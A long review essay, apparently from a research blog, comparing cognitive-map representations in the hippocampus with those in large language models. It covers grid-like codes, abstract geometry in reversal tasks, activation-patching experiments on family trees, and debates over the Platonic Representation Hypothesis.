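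*Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* used competence and warmth instead and found a less clear result. The researchers estimated the lattice's orientation in several regions, but only the estimates from two of them predicted the signal elsewhere. Most of the resulting clusters appeared in an analysis with a looser threshold (p < 0.005) than the more usual 0.001. Because the researchers tested several regions, one or two matches are weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a single region.

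*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) uses a space of emotions with one axis for pleasantness and another for intensity. Participants followed paths through this space as faces changed expression or as one phrase replaced another. The signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was six-fold and generalised between faces and phrases, so it can't depend entirely on what a face looks like. But the six-fold signal was independent of overt behaviour, and a different signal in this region, related to distance, predicted the participants' judgements.

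Other results raise doubts about what the six-fold signal contributes. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people had to apply what they had learned to a rotated version of a task. The six-fold signal in the parietal cortex also rotated, but lagged behind their behaviour, so it can hardly explain how they adapted so quickly. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* looked for six-fold symmetry in brain activity as people heard one vowel glide into another, and found none. Unlike the bird experiment, it measured electrical activity at the scalp and gave listeners no destination to reach, so it is not a failed replication. Still, it suggests that a two-dimensional space is not enough by itself to produce the signal.

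Recordings from rats are more direct evidence that hippocampal cells can map something other than a place. In 2017, Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank trained rats to raise the pitch of a tone with a joystick and release it when the tone reached a target range. Hippocampal and entorhinal cells fired at particular pitches, much as they fire at particular places on a track. Because the pitch rose faster on some trials than on others, the researchers could distinguish cells that followed pitch from time cells. Some of these cells also acted as place cells or grid cells when the rats moved around a box. The cells responded much less when the rats merely heard the tones, so they seem to represent progress through a task rather than sound itself. However, pitch has only one dimension, so this experiment could not show a triangular lattice.

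### Decoders that work in a new context

A map of concepts does not need cells with regular firing fields. Other researchers study whether a population of neurons represents a variable in the same way when other variables change, which they can test with a decoder. This consistency resembles the requirement that a cognitive map be reusable.

Suppose an animal sees one of two images, A or B, and the correct response to each depends on a hidden context. The table shows two ways three neurons could represent the four possible situations.

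| Code | A, context 1 | A, context 2 | B, context 1 | B, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Separate directions | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

A linear decoder trained on all four situations can identify the context perfectly with either code. A decoder trained only on image A learns to use the second neuron. With the first code, this decoder works just as well for image B, but with the second code it always outputs "context 1" for image B and is right only half the time. Researchers call accuracy on such untrained combinations "cross-condition generalisation performance".

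A second measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions in which a change of context moves the activity for different images. It is the cosine of the angle between those directions, and equals 1 for the first code and 0 for the second. Researchers call the geometry abstract when several variables each have a shared direction of this kind.

Silvia Bernardi and colleagues found this geometry in monkeys in 2020. The monkeys learned how to respond to four images and what reward to expect, and the rules for all the images changed together without warning. Neurons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex represented several variables, including the hidden context, in a way that let decoders generalise. The geometry also changed with the monkeys' performance. Simulated neural networks trained on the task developed the same geometry.

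Hristos Courellis and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024, using recordings of single neurons in patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. Again, an unannounced switch reversed the rules for all the images. Someone who understands the task can reverse every answer after one mistake, without first getting each image wrong. Of the regions they recorded from, only the hippocampus represented several variables in an abstract format at once, and only after patients had learned to make this inference. Verbal instructions led to much the same geometry as trial and error.

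### A reversal task for language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapted this task to text. Each line gave one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "zir", a response ("left" or "right") and a reward of $25 or $5. Every 15 to 32 lines, the correct responses to all four words reversed without warning. Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as well as people recruited online.

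Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model was right more often than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. Only 16.2% of the open models' sessions met this standard, a much smaller share than for people, though larger models met it more often. In the sessions that qualified, people recovered to over 90% accuracy immediately after the first mistake and the models to about 80%. Zeng and Wang describe the two curves as strikingly alike, but both had to jump on this trial because the sessions were selected by accuracy on it.

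The geometry is more informative because the selection did not depend on it. The table shows how well decoders could identify the context just before the models responded.

| Measure of context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Accuracy on words left out of training | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

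All three measures were higher when the models made the inference, and were highest in the later layers. The difference was one of degree, since even without inference, a decoder trained on two of the words identified the context for the others about three quarters of the time. Decoders could identify the word itself almost perfectly in sessions with and without inference.

The models differ more from the hippocampus before the next word appears. During this period, people's hippocampi represented context abstractly mainly in sessions with inference. In the models, decoders generalised with an accuracy of about 0.90 even in sessions without inference, compared with 0.93 in sessions with it. Zeng and Wang suggest that this is because the prompt contains the full history of the task. A model can represent the context in a reusable form and still fail to use it, as models often failed to use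 layouts they had learned from walks.

Zeng and Wang then trained the models on sequences from the task, which raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1% and made the context directions more parallel. Both changes could be separate results of learning the task, so this doesn't show that the geometry helps inference. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to make the directions parallel, not to predict the correct responses. The share of sessions with inference still rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the critical trial rose from 45% to 63%. This training helped most in the middle and later layers, where the abstract geometry normally appears.

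This is the best evidence that the geometry matters, but making the directions parallel requires labels for the hidden context of each trial. The models may have benefited from those labels rather than from the parallel arrangement. Training with the same labels but a separate context direction for each word would distinguish the two explanations. A more direct test would be to move a model's activation along the context direction in the middle of a session and see whether its answers to all four words reverse.

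### Neurons and podcasts

Ordinary speech has thousands of words, far more than the four stimuli and two contexts in the reversal task. Researchers can now compare how neurons and language models represent these words, using recordings from epilepsy patients listening to podcasts.

An older idea is that the hippocampus has concept cells, each of which responds to one person or thing. One such cell, reported in 2005, fired in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan, Hayden and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different code for words. The researchers recorded 498 neurons in 15 patients who heard 7,346 words from *The Moth Radio Hour*, and most neurons responded to many unrelated words. The researchers then sorted the neurons' responses into 13 groups and compared the meanings of the words that drove each group most strongly.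 These words were unusually similar in meaning for only one group, and for four groups they were less similar than randomly chosen words.

Interpretability researchers call artificial neurons with such mixed responses polysemantic. One explanation is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across many of them. Yan and Hayden think the hippocampus also represents concepts this way. The distances between the hippocampal patterns for different words correlated with the distances between the words' embeddings, and the correlation grew as Yan and Hayden included more neurons.

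Simulated concept cells did not reproduce this correlation, however narrowly or broadly the researchers tuned them. But in Haga and colleagues' model, where many components each respond to a single topic, the similarity between whole vectors matches human judgements of word similarity about as well as standard word embeddings do. Selective cells and a map of meaning are therefore compatible in principle.

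According to an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, an earlier study by the same research group found that distances between hippocampal responses matched distances between contextual embeddings from BERT. The relationship was reversed with word2vec's static embeddings, so what these neurons represent depends on more than which word the patient heard.

Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, tested whether hippocampal neurons combine words through weighted sums, as attention does. They recorded 356 neurons in 10 patients and found that the response to a word reflected both that word's embedding and a weighted sum of the embeddings of preceding words. They then compared these weights with weights for GPT-2.

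The match was modest, with an average correlation of 0.23 at the best layer and context length. Taken individually, 16% of the words had a significant correlation. The researchers inferred the GPT-2 weights from the model's activations, using the same procedure as for the neurons, rather than taking them from its attention heads. The neurons also encoded a word's position in its clause, but one such signal, a steady rise or fall in firing, explained only 1.5% of the variance in activity.

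Part of the result could simply reflect the similarity of nearby words. A story about a shipwreck is likely to have "sea" and "sail" shortly before "boat". These words have similar embeddings, so the earlier ones would help predict a neuron's response to "boat" even if context did not affect the neuron. In *Open reviews* (2026), a reviewer of the preprint, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, raised this problem. The researchers had tested significance by shuffling the words, which removes the similarity between neighbours and so makes the real data stand out from the shuffled data. The reviewer suggested shifting whole stretches of speech instead. Katlowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can produce false positives. When they repeated the analysis on a fifth of the test data, the effect of the preceding words was no longer significant, which they attribute to the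 smaller sample.

Other recordings suggest that context has little effect on individual neurons. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned and recalled stories about particular people and places. Of the neurons that responded to one of these people or places, 97% responded the same way regardless of the story during learning, and all of them did during recall. Bausch and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate groups of neurons represent an item and its context, and that their coordinated activity supports memory for the combination. Yan and Hayden, by contrast, report that about a quarter of the neurons they studied encoded words only through an interaction with context. The first study and Yan and Hayden's may have sampled different cells, since the first began with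 neurons that respond strongly to a familiar face or place, while Yan and Hayden included every neuron recorded during a podcast.

It is also unclear what the hippocampus does with this information. Nature reported in 2026 that hippocampal neurons encoded meaning-related properties of speech, and could predict upcoming words, in patients under general anaesthesia. These patients were not following a story in any ordinary sense. The code is not specific to the hippocampus, since NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes cortical neurons that reflect grammar and meaning during conversation.

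### Two languages on one map

*The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes recordings from four people who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. A few percent of the neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". Most responded to largely unrelated sets of meanings in the two languages. But the distances between the whole population's activity patterns for different words were similar in both languages. If the patterns for "cat" and "dog" were close together, so were those for "gato" and "perro".

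According to Yan, the two languages use nearly the same neurons, but the map's directions are rotated from one language to the other. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the brain could keep the relations between meanings while preventing the languages from interfering with each other. *Mirror manifolds* reports a similar mix of shared and separate directions for words that patients spoke and words they heard.

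The abstract geometry that Courellis and colleagues found requires directions to stay the same across contexts, whereas Yan's result requires only distances to stay the same across languages. Suppose that going from "cat" to "dog" changes the activity by (1, 0) in English and by (0, 1) in Spanish. The distance is 1 in both languages, but the parallelism score is 0, and a decoder that tells the animals apart in English would fail in Spanish. Grid cells also keep their relations to one another when their lattices rotate between rooms, so the bilingual map is more like remapping than like abstract geometry.

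The researchers also compared the neurons with mBERT, a transformer trained on many languages. Its arrangement of words resembled the brain's in both languages but depended more on spelling. Yan acknowledges that four people and two related languages are a small basis for general claims about meaning.

### Two dimensions and four thousand

Language models have maps of concepts in a looser sense than in the bird experiment. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the classic example, from word2vec, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This works because the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", just as the steps between contexts are nearly parallel in an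 abstract geometry.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Its nearest neighbours included directions for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a film set in San Francisco. Strengthening the bridge's direction made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Some concepts need more than one direction. Language models represent months as points on a circle, and the number of characters in a line as a position on a curve through six dimensions.

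Such a space is much larger than those in the laboratory experiments. Constantinescu and colleagues chose two features and kept everything else about the birds constant. An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should represent. In a space of that size, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Unrelated directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, so it is unremarkable to find that a model represents two variables in perpendicular directions. Parallel directions are much less likely by chance, but a comparison with shuffled data is still necessary because activations are not spread evenly over all their dimensions.

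A six-fold code is also specific to two dimensions. Kim and Maguire (2019), in *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?*, note that the world is often high-dimensional, but most grid-cell research uses a flat surface. In three dimensions, firing fields could be arranged regularly like stacked oranges instead of in a triangular lattice, and a test for six-fold symmetry might miss this pattern.

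Yan and Hayden looked for hexagonal symmetry in how hippocampal neurons respond to words. They predicted each neuron's response to 50,000 nouns and located the clusters of words that would excite it most. The clusters were more evenly spaced than chance but did not form a hexagonal pattern. This is only weak evidence against a grid code for meaning, because they located the clusters on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which distorts distances, and because they studied neurons in the hippocampus, whereas grid cells are mainly in the entorhinal cortex.

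The evidence from language models is even weaker. Zeng and Wang measured how well directions generalise, not whether activity has six-fold symmetry. TEM-t, a transformer with grid-like cells, was trained on walks, not text. Theory also gives little reason to expect grid-like cells in an ordinary language model. The triangular lattices of Dordek and colleagues and of Sorscher and colleagues depend on a non-negativity constraint, but a transformer's activations can be negative. Even with non-negative vectors, Haga and colleagues found grids only for a room, not for Wikipedia.

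Researchers could still run the bird experiment on a language model. They would describe a bird's neck and leg lengths in text, state how the lengths change, and ask which symbol the bird will reach. They could plot every neuron's activity across the whole plane of neck and leg lengths, so they would not have to infer a lattice from the direction of movement. They could then test whether removing any grid-like pattern they find makes the model choose the wrong symbol.

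## Family trees and orderings in large language models

A family tree consists only of people and the links between them, unlike the birds in the concept experiments, which varied along two continuous axes. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Albert Qin, Jonathan Cohen and Gautam Reddy tested whether language models build a map of such links from a short prompt. This is the most direct test so far for a cognitive map in ordinary language models, because they changed the models' activations and compared the resulting answers with the predictions of rival accounts.

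The experiments used 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two stated relationships among three people or things, and a question about a relationship that was either stated or implied. The 14 settings covered four kinds of relations.

| Family | Example statements | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Family trees | Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | Alice is Carol's grandmother |
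| Orderings | Alice is older than Beth. Beth is older than Carol. | Carol is younger than Alice |
| Signed interactions | Gene axs activates bpy. Gene bpy represses chh. | axs represses chh |
| Equivalence | I is equivalent to II. II is incompatible with III. | I is incompatible with III |

The models had no worked examples and no extra training for the task. Those with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the ordinary names, so their performance didn't depend on familiar names.

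### Putting Eve in Beth's place

Qin and colleagues ran what they call mosaic experiments, in which they recorded a model's activations for two prompts, combined parts of both, and had the model answer a question with the combined activations held fixed. The answer shows which relationships the model can recover from the mosaic. The method builds on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied how models track which colour belongs to which shape in prompts about a green square and a blue circle. Feng and Steinhardt found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to the two members of each pair.

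In the first mosaic, one prompt is about Alice, Beth and Carol. The other reads "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." In every layer, the researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If models record a relationship as a tag on the second name, the copied activations should include the tag "has mother Daisy". If models store the family's structure separately from the names, Eve should take Beth's place and have Alice as her mother.

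Gemma-3-27B answered that Eve's mother was Alice, and its probability for Daisy was barely higher than before the change. It also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, although the second sentence in the mosaic was still "Beth has daughter Carol". When asked for Alice's daughter, it split the probability between Beth and Eve, as if both names belonged to the same person.

A stored list of words could not produce these answers, because "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol" does not link Eve to Carol. Storing mother–daughter pairs joined by a shared name would fail for the same reason. Qin and colleagues conclude that the activations contain three abstract symbols, one for each person, and that the model binds names to them. They found similar results in all 14 settings and in every model that could do the task.

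These symbols could still be labels for the order in which people are mentioned. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found such an order code and showed that changing it affects which items a model binds together. Qin and colleagues did rule out that the symbols encode a name's position in the text. When they inserted blank tokens so that "Alice" stood where "Beth" normally did, and vice versa, the answers barely changed. But Alice was still the first person mentioned, so an order label would have moved with her activations.

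The main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because a label such as "second person" would still separate structure from names. But with such a label, Beth's symbol would not itself represent her place in the family. One could test this by taking Eve's activations from a prompt that describes the same kind of family starting from the youngest person. Order may also be only part of the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that models retrieve a bound item in three ways: by the position of its group, by the other item in the group, and by a direct pointer to the item itself.

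### Swapping roles with a vector

If names and roles are separate, the simplest way to combine them is to add their vectors. The activation for a name n in role s would then be

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

Moving from one role to another would add the same vector to the activation for every name. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and Daisy's is (5, 2) as the grandmother and (4, 5) as the granddaughter. The difference is (−1, 3). If Alice's activation is (1, 4) as the grandmother, adding this difference gives (0, 7), which should represent Alice as the granddaughter.

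Qin and colleagues estimated the difference from two prompts with Daisy at opposite ends of the family. When they added it to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places. This is the same arithmetic as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", but for roles introduced in the prompt.

The swap worked in most settings and models. The exceptions were all orderings, including east-west and north-south. The researchers suspect that later tokens hold copies of the original roles, which the swap left unchanged. The two equivalence settings can't test the idea, because exchanging the first and third items makes no difference if they are equal.

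### Joining the links when the question comes

A model using path integration would compute Carol's place in the family tree while reading. Starting from Alice, it would apply "has daughter" once to reach Beth and again to reach Carol. Qin and colleagues call this prospective composition. In retrospective composition, the model stores each link separately and joins them only when a question requires it.

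To distinguish the two, they used a second prompt that differed only in its first link: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Carol is Alice's sister. They copied this prompt's activations from "has daughter" through "Carol" into the original prompt. Carol should then become Alice's sister if those activations held her location in the family, but remain Alice's granddaughter if they held only her link to Beth.

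Carol generally remained the granddaughter, and the result was similar across settings and models. Models therefore seem to store something like a graph of links rather than a set of coordinates.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using prompts that put objects into boxes, moved them and took them out. At the last token before CodeLlama-13B's answer, linear probes predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question with nearly 0.9 accuracy (chance was about 0.5). Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). The model gathered the relevant facts once it had the question, instead of keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes. To handle removals, it used a tag that made it less likely to name the removed object at all. Tang and colleagues predicted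 that this crude method would cause mistakes, and then observed them.

Retrospective composition has exceptions, mainly in family trees. When Qin and colleagues reversed the experiment and copied Carol from the three-generation family into the one where Beth is Alice's mother, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions as if Carol were still Alice's granddaughter, but answered another according to the family she had been copied into. It also had trouble with the link between Beth and Carol, which both prompts state.

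Locations would explain the trouble with Beth and Carol. Beth is one generation above Alice in the mosaic, while Carol's copied activations would place her two generations below Alice, so Beth and Carol would be three generations apart and could not be mother and daughter. The copied activations might have included a duplicate of the link between Alice and Beth, but that would not explain the trouble.

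Llama-3.1-70B also departed from the usual pattern. Its activations at the second relation word, such as "daughter", depended on both links, while those at the final name depended mainly on the second link. Some models therefore seem to hold both kinds of information, and nobody knows what determines which kind they use.

### A false memory that works one way

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model with this kind of map has to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name bound to that role. In attention, the first lookup requires names in the keys and roles in the values, while the last requires roles in the keys and names in the values.

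Qin and colleagues tested the order of these lookups by erasing names from selected keys and values. They did this by replacing each key or value with its average over 100 prompts with different names. Models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but failed with the reverse arrangement.

The researchers then erased names from more and more of the remaining keys and values. In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, or 1% of the total, were enough for the model to answer questions about family trees. Other cases needed more, such as 14% for family trees in Llama-3.1-8B and 11% for gene networks in Gemma-3-27B. The selected keys and values were sufficient but not necessary, because at some stages the model could also answer using only the discarded ones.

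Changing this small set can create a false memory. The researchers replaced the selected values at "Alice" with the corresponding values for "Daisy" and left the keys unchanged.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Alice's daughter? | Beth | Beth |
| Who is Beth's mother? | Alice | Daisy |

To answer the first question, the model uses Alice's name to find her role, which depends on the unchanged keys. For the second, its last step is to retrieve a name from the changed values. Yes-or-no questions contain both names, so the model can look up both roles and compare them. When the researchers changed Alice's keys instead, the model answered "yes" both when asked if Beth's mother was Daisy and when asked if Daisy's daughter was Beth. Edits of this kind sometimes failed for orderings, perhaps because other keys and values held copies of the same information.

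The two answers in the table can't both be true of the same family. If the model stored a set of coordinates, with one position for each person, the answers couldn't contradict each other, because those positions would fix the relationship in both directions. The two lookups normally agree because they come from the same sentence, but the way the model stores them doesn't guarantee it.

### Longer orderings

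Qin and colleagues tested very small maps, with three names and two links, and did not let the models reason in writing before answering. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied longer chains. They gave language models ten comparisons that ordered 11 people by height, then asked about pairs up to six steps apart. In another test, the prompt contained no comparisons, and the models had to use facts learned in training, such as the populations of countries.

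A model that compares two items by joining the links between them one at a time should be less accurate on distant pairs, because there are more steps to get wrong, while a model that reads positions off an internal scale should be more accurate on them, because the positions are further apart. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy fell with distance for the new orderings and rose for the familiar ones. Forty people showed the same contrast between new pictures and pictures whose order they had learned. When the models reasoned in writing, nearly all needed longer reasoning for distant pairs in the new orderings.

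A transformer trained to compare only neighbouring items can still learn an internal scale. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Nishit Singh, 2026) explains why. Suppose the network compares items by a score, neighbouring scores must differ by at least 1, and training favours small vectors. For five items, the smallest vectors that meet this condition lie along one line, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. In a small transformer that learned 15 items this way, positions along the main direction had a correlation of 0.96 with the true order, and the network was more confident about distant pairs.

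Russin and colleagues also showed that Qwen3-32B uses different mechanisms for familiar and new orderings. Erasing the direction that represented rank made the model worse at comparing the populations of US states from memory, but not at reasoning from comparisons in the prompt. Switching off 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended to the relevant comparisons, made it worse at reasoning from the prompt but not at comparing populations from memory. Qin and colleagues' finding about separate links therefore applies to what a model has just read, and doesn't conflict with the evidence that models hold scales or maps of what they learned in training.

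Qin and colleagues point out that written reasoning could also change the map itself, because every token a model writes adds new activations. Once the model has written that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, it can look up that link directly.

### Comparison with the hippocampus

The language models separate names from structure, as TEM does. Whittington and colleagues also trained TEM on family trees and on orderings of four to six items. Like TEM, the language models can search in both directions. But they add the codes for names and structure instead of multiplying them, so, like TEM-t, they don't need a separate unit for every pairing.

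Joining links when a question is asked differs from TEM's path integration, but it may be how the hippocampus connects separate events. In a typical experiment, people learn that A goes with B and that B goes with C, then have to link A to C. According to *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, some accounts hold that the brain combines the two memories during learning, and others that it stores them separately and combines them at retrieval.

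*Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* (Banino, Koster and colleagues, 2016) found that people who were better at such inferences also remembered the original pairs better, and its simulations favoured the account in which people combine the pairs at retrieval. *The effects of episodic context on memory integration* notes that brain imaging supports both accounts. The debate about the hippocampus is unsettled, and the language models resemble one side of it.

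Both people and models can learn a structure and still fail to make inferences from it. *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* reports signs of a learned ordering in brain activity even when inference was no better than chance. The paper suggests that a system like TEM might hold the structure but fail at the extra steps of path integration that an inference requires.

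When the models combine links from new statements in a prompt, the process may be closer to prefrontal working memory than to a hippocampal map. Russin and colleagues compare switching off the attention heads to damage in the prefrontal cortex, which left patients unable to order names from scrambled statements. They compare erasing the rank direction to hippocampal damage in rodents, which usually remember the pairs they have learned but can't make inferences from them. These parallels are loose, since many kinds of damage can lower accuracy on the same task.

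Qin and colleagues stress that their models only approximate a classical symbol-processing machine, which stores symbols and applies rules to them. Researchers could use larger families to test how far this description holds. In a chain of three people, only one path connects any two of them, so no second path could give a different answer. If Alice and Carol were connected through two different relatives, researchers could check whether a model reached the same answer by joining the links along each path.

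## Do brains and transformers converge on the same map

Language models seem to store the links of a family tree separately and join them when asked a question, and people may do the same with separate memories. Whether a resemblance like this counts as convergence depends on which of four claims is meant. The weakest is that the same information can be read from both systems. A stronger claim is that both arrange this information in a similar geometry. A further claim is that both use the same algorithm. The fourth is that the same cause, such as the structure of the world or the need to predict, shaped both.

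A sundial and a wristwatch meet some of these conditions but fail another. A person can read the hour from either, both place successive hours next to each other around a centre, and the Earth's daily rotation explains both layouts. But the sundial uses a shadow and the wristwatch uses a quartz crystal, and studying the dials more closely would never reveal this difference.

### The same information

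A decoder can recover a rat's location from its place cells, and a probe can recover a city's location from Llama 2. These results are interesting only if a system must build something like a map to have this information. Static word vectors already cast doubt on that for language, and in 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love raised the same doubt for space.

Researchers fed views from many positions in a virtual room to networks designed to recognise objects. Many units resembled place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, although nobody had trained the networks to navigate. Untrained networks with random weights also contained such units. The researchers could still decode location after excluding the units that looked most spatial.

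Place fields can appear even in a random network. Nearby positions give similar views, and a random network tends to turn similar inputs into similar activations. A unit that happens to respond strongly to one view will therefore also respond to the views around it, so plotting its activity on a map of the floor will show a place field.

Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a model on what a simulated animal would see. The model extracted features that change slowly, then represented them with few units active at a time. Whether it developed place cells or head-direction cells depended only on how the animal moved.

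The natural reply is that a place cell does more than fire in one place. Place cells remap when the room changes, and grid cells in mice tracked the animals' movements in complete darkness, where a network that only receives images would have no useful input. I think this reply succeeds, but making it means giving up the original argument.

The evidence for a hippocampal map now comes from how cells respond when conditions change, rather than from the fact that location can be read from their activity. Interventions provide the same kind of evidence for language models, so editing a network's internal representation of an Othello board tells us more about the network than accurately decoding longitude with a probe.

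### Shadows of the same world

The best-known argument for a shared geometry is about artificial networks and mentions brains only in passing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, and in this analogy images and sentences are shadows of the same world.

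The measure compares neighbours in a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Each image gets two lists: the ten other images that the vision model represents most similarly to it, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to its caption. The image's score is the fraction of those captions that belong to images in the first list, so three matches out of ten give 0.3. The overall score is the average across all images.

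Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

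Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a system has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The first reason applies only if the systems face broadly the same tasks, and Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems might not converge. A rat's hippocampus has to guide the rat home and a language model has to continue a text, so this argument gives little reason to expect their representations to match. It has more force for the parts of the human brain that handle language.

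There is also a mathematical argument. Suppose the world is a series of discrete events, and a camera and a writer each record every event in a unique way. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under some further conditions, the dot product of two observations' vectors becomes

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) + constant

which is the pointwise mutual information that also underlies word vectors. Since each event has exactly one image and one description, the probabilities are the same for both, and so are the dot products. As a check, Huh and colleagues compared how often colours occur together in images and in text. Both gave roughly the layout of colours that people perceive.

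The theory's weak premise is that each event has a unique recording in each medium. Many captions fit one photograph, and no photograph can show that someone believes in freedom of speech. The theory also predicts more than the experiment tests. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that identical dot products would mean identical distances, but the neighbour score does not compare distances.

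### Ten neighbours out of fifteen million

If a set of 1,024 images contains only a few cars, any two models that recognise cars will choose the same neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added more candidates. With millions available, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both are sensible.

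The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. A score of 0.008 means the models share about one neighbour for every 12 images. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the harder task alone doesn't explain the fall.

Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the candidates. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. The tendency for agreement to rise with language ability has also weakened. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend from the original models predicted the scores of newer models less accurately than guessing their average would have.

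Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider networks get higher scores by chance on measures that compare all the similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). If two networks produce unrelated random activations with d dimensions for n items, their expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 at 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 at 4,096, even though the networks have nothing in common. For the same number of items, the chance score for overlap between ten nearest neighbours is about 0.01 at any width.

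Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers make a high match by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correlation between CKA and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are near each other.

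Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already a coarse measure, so the similarity that remains after the correction is the same broad overlap of categories. This seems right, but it doesn't restore the results for CKA, and it leaves Gröger and colleagues' hypothesis true only of rather large neighbourhoods.

The distinction between relations and distances is perhaps more important. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections and counted the connections that two models shared. This compares the overall layout but not the lengths. Agreement rose with the models' ability, as it did for neighbours. When shared connections also had to have similar lengths, agreement dropped and the trend with ability flattened.

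Their test of length is severe, however. A shared connection counts for

exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ)

where a and b are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. If the lengths differ by 10%, the connection counts for 0.91 at the tolerant setting of τ = 1, but for less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01, which You and colleagues call moderate. Models could fail that test and still have much the same distances to within a few per cent.

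Some errors lower the scores. A single caption leaves out most of a scene, and Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats what is peculiar to each caption as noise. With two captions per video clip, his method predicted the agreement that averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions would give, with an average error of at most 0.004. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter model on the raw scores, but after the correction for noise it fell behind the Pythia family on one of two datasets.

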